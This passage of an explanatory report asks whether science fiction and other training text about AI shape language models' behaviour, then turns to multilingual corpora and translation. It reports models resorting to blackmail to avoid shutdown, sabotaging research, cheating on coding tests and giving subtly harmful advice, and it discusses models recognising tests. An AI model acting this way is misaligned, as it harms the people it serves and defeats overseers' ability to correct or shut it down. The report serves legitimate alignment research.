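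In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name and had done less to change what the model expected of other AIs. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. Journalists who blamed fiction therefore had some support from Anthropic's own researchers, although the company's public statement blamed internet text about evil AI more generally.

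To change the expectations, the researchers had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, none of them specifically about blackmail, significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

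Fiction worked better for Anthropic than for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's stories explained the AI's reasons and described its inner life, and many showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well. They also used larger models and different tests than Tice and colleagues, so the two results are hard to compare.

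### Whether fiction was the cause

A remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient remedy contained no stories about AI. It was a set of chats, only 3 million tokens long, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests, and the chats reduced this to roughly zero. Their success doesn't show that Claude had resorted to blackmail because it had too little practice in giving advice.

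*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The post and the discussion below it offer other explanations that fit the same results. Claude could have imitated human blackmailers, such as a resentful employee about to lose his job. Reinforcement learning could have given it a weak drive for power. The test is also contrived, since a thriller writer would use the same details, an affair in the inbox and an imminent shutdown, to set up a blackmail plot.

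Kutasov and colleagues only partly answer the second of these explanations. Misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, which they take as a sign that later training was not to blame. However, they ran this experiment on tasks chosen to make the model harmless, so training in coding or other skills could still have increased misbehaviour.

One commenter replied that the stories' success is still evidence, because it shows that expectations from pretraining can affect behaviour even after post-training. That is right, and it makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. But it doesn't help decide whether Claude's expectations came from HAL or from a human blackmailer.

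The LessWrong post also argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not need stories to discover the advantages of staying switched on. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they could not pursue their assigned goal after a shutdown. HAL gives Bowman much the same reason when it refuses to let him back into the ship. The resemblance is weak evidence that the models borrowed from fiction, because any system with a goal could reach that conclusion when its existence is threatened. The post adds that even if fiction were the cause, the company that trained on it would be responsible, not the novelists.

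### Learning from human characters

Some later experiments make it more plausible that models may learn bad behavior from human characters, such as blackmailers, rather than from fictional AIs like HAL. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of text.) In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser responds to an insult with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. In the paper's preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people.

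In a 2023 study, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced particular answers from a language model. For an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was a story about a human struggling to survive in the desert. So even if a developer removed every film summary that mentions HAL, the training data would still contain plenty of characters who want to live.

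Some characters influence the assistant more than others. When helpful and dismissive characters in the stories had different verbal quirks, the assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. If pretraining works in the same way, HAL should have more influence than the Terminator, because HAL is polite and knowledgeable and starts out as a trusted assistant. Nobody has tested this, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary pretraining text, which any real corpus would contain.

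Anthropic has found that even before post-training, models associate the assistant character with therapists, consultants and coaches. An assistant may therefore draw more on these professions than on any robot. But Anthropic describes HAL 9000 and the Terminator as "concerning baggage" for an AI and suggests adding better role models to the training text.

### Larger models and later training

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues reused the documents from Tice and colleagues. They made three versions of a normally pretrained model about the size of the company's o4-mini, training one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and leaving the third without either set. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training.

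On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked as Tice and colleagues would have predicted, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests, most of the differences disappeared. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores were about the same.

The researchers also ran a slightly adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail test. As expected, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs. Surprisingly, both did better than the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model. They may also help it recognise a test. All three models had already been trained on ordinary web text, including its science fiction, so the experiment measured the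 effect of the extra documents, not of the stories in models' usual training data.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) found that a small amount of later training can cancel the influence of many documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fair rules or by price. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents in which AI clerks follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

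This result fits the idea that Claude relied on its pretraining data where safety training had left a gap. It also suggests that a few relevant examples can close such a gap, whatever the pretraining data contained. Baines and colleagues compared documents that show an AI applying a rule with documents that only describe it. Where later training didn't cover a rule, the documents that showed it being applied had more effect. By analogy, a retold plot in which a computer resists disconnection should influence a model more than an essay about whether humans will stay in control.

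Nearly all of these experiments used text written by AI, which may be a poor substitute for novels and news reports. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written web documents did not make models broadly misaligned without also making them incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same documents produced misalignment without incoherence, in up to about 10% of responses. Fine-tuning is much briefer than pretraining, so this doesn't show that human stories are harmless. The result makes the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues more important, because that experiment changed how much human writing about AI the models were trained on.

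### Films, technical writing and language

The filter removed text about film characters along with news reports and technical papers about AI, so the result doesn't show which kind of text mattered. The added documents were just as varied, and included science fiction passages, film summaries, research papers, lectures and textbook chapters. The test questions came from blog posts, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself, for example, comes up often in such writing but rarely in films. Much of the fall from 45% to 31% could therefore come from removing essays about AI risk, and little of it from removing text about HAL and Skynet.

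Kutasov and colleagues did not remove anything from Claude's pretraining corpus, so they also could not separate the effects of fiction about AI from those of technical writing about its risks. To do so, a researcher would have to train one model without the fiction and another without the technical writing, removing the same amount of text from each model's training data.

The experiments provide even less evidence about language. Tice and colleagues describe their models as trained in English. Post-training included about 100,000 conversations from Aya, a multilingual collection, but these made up less than 5% of the total, and all four models received them. Kutasov and colleagues do not compare languages. A direct test would add the same documents about misbehaving AIs to two models' training data, in English for one and Japanese for the other, then ask both models the same questions in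 each language.

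## Whether text in other languages gives a model anything new

Even a test that added the same documents in English and in Japanese would not show what real Japanese text contributes, because Japanese writers also tell stories that English-language writers don't. For example, a corpus with more Japanese text contains more stories about the robot cat Doraemon. On one view, such text widens a model's alignment prior (its starting expectations about how AIs behave) by teaching it that machines can want things other than survival or control.

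The opposite view is that text in other languages mostly repeats the English picture of AI. This text makes up a small part of a typical training corpus, much of it is translated from English, and some of the rest consists of stories like *Enthiran* that themselves borrow from Hollywood. Models also seem to handle other languages partly through English.

The disagreement is about how much independent text there is, whether a model keeps what it learns in one language separate from what it learns in another, and whether unfamiliar stories would make the model behave better.

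### How much text there is

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a foundation has been collecting since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the languages of pages in the archive's August 2026 crawl that had at least 500 characters of main text. It estimated that 35.9% were only in English, 37.3% had no English, 25.0% combined English with at least one other language, and 1.7% had no recorded language. The English-only share had fallen only slightly, from 39.0% in 2019.

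The text that models learn from is much more heavily English than that. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had several open models write 100,000 texts each without a prompt, then identified the language of every text. They assumed that an unprompted model will use languages in roughly the proportions it learned from.

| Source of text | English | Largest other language |
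|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (United States) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japan) | 73.7% | Japanese, 21.3% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4% | Japanese, 36.4% |

Even the two Japanese models wrote far more English than Japanese. The percentages are rough, though. Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose developer had published its language shares, and it ranked the languages in nearly the right order. That check doesn't show whether the estimated shares are accurate. Apart from Llama 2, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have a different mixture of languages.

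A language's share of the pages in Common Crawl can differ widely from its share of the world's speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Arabic has 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers, Chinese has 5.6% and 14.3%, and Japanese has 5.6% and 1.5%. Japan has the best case for a lasting tradition of its own, and Japanese has almost four times as much of the text as its number of speakers would predict, while Arabic stories about machines make up very little of it.

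Developers can get more text in other languages from *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), a free corpus of about 30 trillion tokens, 45% of them in languages other than English. But most of this text has little to do with fiction. In most of the languages checked, the most common kind of text was narrative, mainly news reports. In the larger European languages, descriptions of things for sale were about as common or more common. In as many as 25 of the smaller languages, more than half of the documents came from websites about the Bible.

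None of these measurements gives the number of documents about AI, which is the relevant figure here. If newspapers elsewhere resemble the German ones, much of the text about AI available to a model in other languages is about companies and government strategies.

### How much of it is translation

Translated pages add words to a corpus but few new stories. A Spanish translation of a plot summary of *Terminator 2* teaches a model the Spanish words for missiles and judgment day, but Skynet behaves exactly as it does in the original. Adding the same summary in more languages repeats that story.

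Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) measured translation on the web in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They joined a large collection of matched sentence pairs into sets. For example, if "hello" matches "hola" on one page and "olá" on another, all three go into one set. The sets contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of those sentences were in sets covering three or more languages. The larger the set, the worse its translations scored on an automatic quality test, which Thompson and colleagues take as evidence that machines produced most of them.

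The 57.1% figure is a share of the sentences that have a translation, not of the whole web, and most sentences have none. In English 9.4% of sentences had one, and in French 17.5%. Those figures count both originals and their translations, so we can't tell from them how much French text began as English. Machine translation is a much bigger problem in languages with little text. A sentence and its translations covered 8.6 languages on average among the ten smallest languages, compared with 4.0 among the ten largest, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large part of all web text in the small languages is machine translated.

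Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1% of those that existed in eight or more, while books, arts and entertainment fell from 8.0% to 5.4%. Thompson and colleagues looked for the sources of 100 of the much-translated opinion sentences and found that most came from shallow articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. Somebody had apparently written these in English to earn advertising money and then machine-translated them into every available language.

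Mass translation of material unrelated to robots, such as tips for boat owners, probably dilutes stories about AI in small languages more than it spreads Hollywood's stories. The American plots are more likely to reach these languages through texts that somebody chose to translate, such as film summaries, news agency reports and novels.

Thompson and colleagues used pages that Common Crawl collected between December 2017 and February 2020, before chatbots made translation even easier. There seems to be no later count on the same scale, but there are partial substitutes. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, a set of figures from an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 15% of websites had more than one language in April 2026, with an average of five each. At that rate, 100 websites would have 160 language versions, 60 of them additional versions of a site that already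 exists in another language. Among the million most visited sites, 33.7% are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each, so about two-thirds of the versions are additional. An additional version may be only a few pages long, and the first version isn't always in English.

People are inconsistent at spotting translated text. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers read random documents from their corpus and mark the unnatural ones, which included lists of search terms as well as obvious machine translation. They estimate that 24–30% of the Czech documents, 13–23% of the Japanese and 2–5% of the Russian are unnatural. But one Czech reader marked 34% of documents and another only 1%, and both would have missed good translations. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that programs trained to recognise machine translation work well on the kind of text they learned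 from, but less reliably when the subject or the translation system is new. A developer therefore can't simply filter a corpus to keep only what Japanese people wrote.

Some developers choose to train models on translated text. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), researchers translated a collection of high-quality English web pages into nine languages, producing 1.7 trillion tokens, and trained a small model on them. It equalled or beat well-known multilingual models on reasoning tests in languages other than English. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) extends the approach to 36 languages. Translation makes sense for teaching arithmetic, which is the same in Swahili as in English, but it also carries over whatever ideas about AI the English pages contain.

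AI-written text can also carry English expectations into other languages, since a chatbot that learned mostly from English may well use English plots when asked for a story in Polish. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 AI had written or edited text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without English. This supports the view that other languages add something, because a larger share of their text still comes from people alone. But the share for pages without English is rising by almost five percentage points a year.

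Text originally written in another language can also resemble English text. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compares 10,000 web documents from each of four languages on twelve features of storytelling. The German and French documents resembled the English ones most, while the Arabic ones emphasized places more. The comparison used machine translations into English, which may have erased some differences, and it did not examine plots about AI.

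### What quantity and independence do to the average

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about AI, 900 of them in English, and 30% of the English ones tell the uprising plot. If the other 100 are independent and only 10% of them tell it, the plot appears in 270 + 10 = 280 documents, or 28% of the corpus. If 80 of the 100 are instead translations of typical English documents, the translations add 24 documents with the plot and the remaining 20 add two, for a total of 296, or 29.6%. The table repeats the calculation for a corpus with 500 documents in English and 500 in other languages.

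| Documents about AI | Other languages fully independent | 80% of other languages translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| 900 English, 100 other | 28% | 29.6% |
| 500 English, 500 other | 20% | 28% |

Both figures are 28% because a set of 500 documents that is 80% translated contains 100 independent ones, which lower the average exactly as much as 100 independent documents do in the smaller set. A developer who increases the Japanese part of a corpus fivefold by adding translations gains nothing by this measure.

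The example understates how much translation can spread the uprising plot, because it assumes that translators choose works at random, while studios and publishers export what sells. If half of the 80 translated documents told the uprising plot, its share of the corpus would reach 31.2%, and adding the other languages would make the corpus more like Hollywood than the English text alone.

It also assumes that only 10% of the independent documents tell the uprising plot. The figure could be higher, because a text can have original wording and a borrowed plot, as Derecki's Polish review did. If it were 25%, the share in the first corpus would be 29.5%, almost the same as with the translations.

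### Whether a model keeps languages apart

A developer can use an average over the whole corpus to anticipate a model's behavior only if the model combines what it learns from different languages. Otherwise, it might predict an AI uprising 10% of the time when users write in Japanese and 30% when they write in English.

Some knowledge clearly depends on text in one language. Takase and Honda compared Llama 3.1 with a version that other developers had trained further on about 210 billion tokens of Japanese. On JAQKET, a test of knowledge about Japan, the original scored 27.5 and the Japanese version 65.5. Across a range of models, they found that scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese, whereas scores on subjects such as mathematics rose with the total amount of training in any language. This is good evidence that Japanese text gives a model knowledge that English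 text doesn't. But a model that can identify Doraemon won't necessarily predict that an AI will act like him.

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) distinguish questions that have the same answer in every language, such as what percentage of the human body is water, from questions whose answer depends on where the person asking lives, such as which emergency number to call. They took a version of Google's Gemma with 12 billion parameters and applied four methods that make its internal handling of different languages more similar. All four raised its average score on general knowledge, by up to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered its score on local questions, by up to 3.4 points. Of the successive layers in which the model processes text, the middle ones were the easiest place to adjust shared knowledge, and deeper ones the easiest place to adjust local knowledge.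 So a model can hold different answers for different languages, and a developer can damage those answers while trying to improve something else. Nobody knows whether models treat the conduct of an AI more like shared knowledge or more like local knowledge.

Moral judgement is closer to conduct than general knowledge is. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' choices with those of people who answered in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

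The answers changed with the language, but the ideas behind them changed much less. Farid and colleagues examined the explanations of the model that did best overall. It relied mainly on weighing consequences in five of the six languages, and gave more weight to duty only in Hindi. The models' choices also didn't follow the values that speakers of each language reported in a questionnaire. The low score in Hindi may simply mean that the models are worse at Hindi. If stories about AI work in the same way, a model could behave differently in Arabic without having learned anything from Arab writers.

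Farid and colleagues also searched the training text of one model, OLMo 2, for phrases that appeared in its answers. Of the web documents that matched its Chinese answers, 89% were in Chinese, and for Spanish the figure was 85%. The search finds only identical wording, and a Chinese sentence will hardly ever match an English document, so the search would miss an English novel that had shaped a Chinese answer. The figures are therefore not strong evidence that the model draws on Chinese text when it writes Chinese.

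Other results suggest that English serves as a common base. In *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), Srivastav took two small models that were writing in Chinese and removed the part of their internal signal that marks the language. Doing this in the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18% in one model and from 93% to 26% in the other, and the text shifted towards English. Srivastav also made a model that was refusing a harmful request in Spanish switch to English, and it kept refusing. The shift towards English in the first experiment doesn't show that the models also fall back on English values, because the experiment only concerns the output language. The refusal is more suggestive, since the decision stayed the same when the language changed, but it is a single example from a very small model.

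The closest evidence on conduct comes from *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), which started from a version of Llama 3.1 trained on 3,000 artificial documents about compassion for animals. The researchers trained one copy further on English examples of helpful answers and another on English programming tasks. On English questions about animals, the programming copy scored 32 percentage points higher for compassion than the helpful one. On questions in other languages, it still scored 26 points higher (48.6% against 22.9%).

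English-only training had therefore shifted a value in languages it didn't contain. If expectations about how an AI should act carry across languages as compassion for animals did, post-training in English could also overwrite whatever a model had picked up from Japanese stories. On a second test, of general moral reasoning, however, the programming copy led by 25.5 points in English, but the lead disappeared when Seawell and colleagues added questions in Malay and Hindi. Part of the reason was that the two copies often didn't answer in the language of the question. The programming copy replied in Hindi to 60% of the Hindi questions and the helpful copy to only 23%, and both scored worse when they answered in Hindi. A model's "Hindi" results can thus consist largely of English answers, and the same may be true of some results in the test on animals.

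Even if a model represents "robot" in the same way in two languages, it may not act in the same way in both. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Changing how the text was split into tokens made the models' internal representations of two languages much more alike, but hardly changed how much one language helped with the other. Adding English made the models better at predicting French, made little difference to German, and made them slightly worse at Arabic and Chinese. Predicting text is very different from choosing an action, but the result shows that similar representations don't guarantee shared learning.

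These experiments cover emergency numbers, moral dilemmas, refusals and animals, but not stories about AI. Their results are too inconsistent to settle by analogy what a model does with Skynet and Doraemon. At most, they suggest that some local knowledge stays tied to its language, while values from later training often spread across languages.

This uncertainty makes it risky to rely on averages across languages. Suppose a developer tests a model in ten languages and finds that it chooses the misaligned action 20% of the time. The rate might be 20% in every language, or 15% in nine of them and 65% in the tenth. If English were one of the nine, testing only in English would miss the higher rate. It would also miss a lower rate in another language, so finding no effect in English tests doesn't show that stories in other languages have no effect.

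### Whether different stories would be safer

A model with a wider range of expectations will not necessarily behave better. In the example with 1,000 documents, adding stories from other languages lowered the share with uprisings because only 10% of those stories contained one. If 60% of them had, the overall share would have risen from the English figure of 30% to 33%. Czech, Polish and Soviet writers all wrote their own stories about robot revolts, so the share could be higher than in English for some countries and periods.

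Stories without an AI uprising can also set a bad example for a model. Fei Dao's lying robot lets nothing stop it from completing its task, like the models that chose blackmail, and Han Song's Amando runs everyone's life for them. If a developer removed every trace of HAL from the training data and added these two stories, the data would contain fewer rebellious AIs, but the model might be no less likely to resist a shutdown.

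An obedient machine, such as the Egyptian robot maid Ruby, is only as safe as the person who gives the orders, and in *AI Amok* a villain gives them. English-language safety tests are good at looking for behavior like HAL's or Skynet's because the test designers know those plots. A model that had learned to defer to powerful officials, or to hide bad news to spare someone embarrassment, might pass such tests easily.

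A better argument for variety starts from the suggestion by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model has already learned. If they are right, training a model on text about more kinds of good machines gives its developers more characters to select from. Doraemon and Xia Jia's companion robots would then be useful even if they were rare, provided that post-training could find and strengthen them.

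The experiments by Tice and colleagues count somewhat against this argument, because novels with a kind AI worked much less well than documents about dilemmas like those in the test. Doraemon stories are closer to the novels, since they are mostly about a robot lending a boy gadgets. A developer who only wants better conduct can write suitable documents directly, in any language. Text by Japanese or Arab authors has other benefits, especially for people who want a model that knows their culture, but nobody has shown that it makes an AI safer.

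### The missing experiment

To find out whether stories in other languages change a model's conduct, researchers would have to train the same model several times and swap only the text about AI. Everything else in the corpus would stay the same, including a large amount of ordinary text in both languages, so that every version could read and write both. With English and Japanese, four versions would be enough to separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the language:

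1. AI documents by English-language writers, in the original English.
2. The same documents in Japanese translation.
3. AI documents by Japanese writers, in the original Japanese.
4. The same documents in English translation.

The Japanese documents differ from the English ones in both story and language, so comparing only the originals would not separate the effects of the two. Adding translations helps, but translated text reads differently from text originally written in the language. Comparing all four versions, the two sets of originals and their translations, largely cancels out that difference. The invented percentages in this table show how often a model trained on each version might choose a misaligned action.

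| The model reads the AI documents in | English-language writers | Japanese writers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45% (original) | 37% (translated) |
| Japanese | 43% (translated) | 39% (original) |

The two groups of writers differ by eight points in English and four in Japanese, an average of six. Each group's texts are originals in its own language and translations in the other, so any effect of translation raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount. Averaging the two cancels that effect, leaving six points as the effect of the stories. Both rows average 41%, so the language itself made no difference. Originals average 42% and translations 40%, so translation has an effect of two points. The method assumes that translating into Japanese changes a text about as much as translating into English does, which the researchers would have to check.

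A fifth version with no text about AI would show whether either set of stories had any effect. All five versions would need the same post-training, and the researchers should test them in both languages before and after it. Native speakers should write some of the Japanese questions, because a translated question about an American office may prompt an American story. The researchers should also record the language of each answer, because the models in the study by Seawell and colleagues often replied in English.

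von Rad and colleagues have shown that the training itself is manageable. Their models learned from equal amounts of two languages, and they compared each with a model that had read the same amount of one language alone. A model with a billion parameters may be too weak to give sensible answers to a dilemma about its own shutdown, however. At the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues spent on each of their larger models, training all five versions three times, to separate real effects from chance, would cost about $525,000.

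The meaning of the result would depend on which Japanese documents the researchers chose. If they picked *Doraemon*, *Astro Boy* and other distinctive works, they would learn whether such stories can change a model. To learn whether Japanese writing about AI in general changes a model, they would need a random sample of everything Japanese writers have put online about AI, including company news, reviews of *The Terminator* and local stories in which robots rebel.
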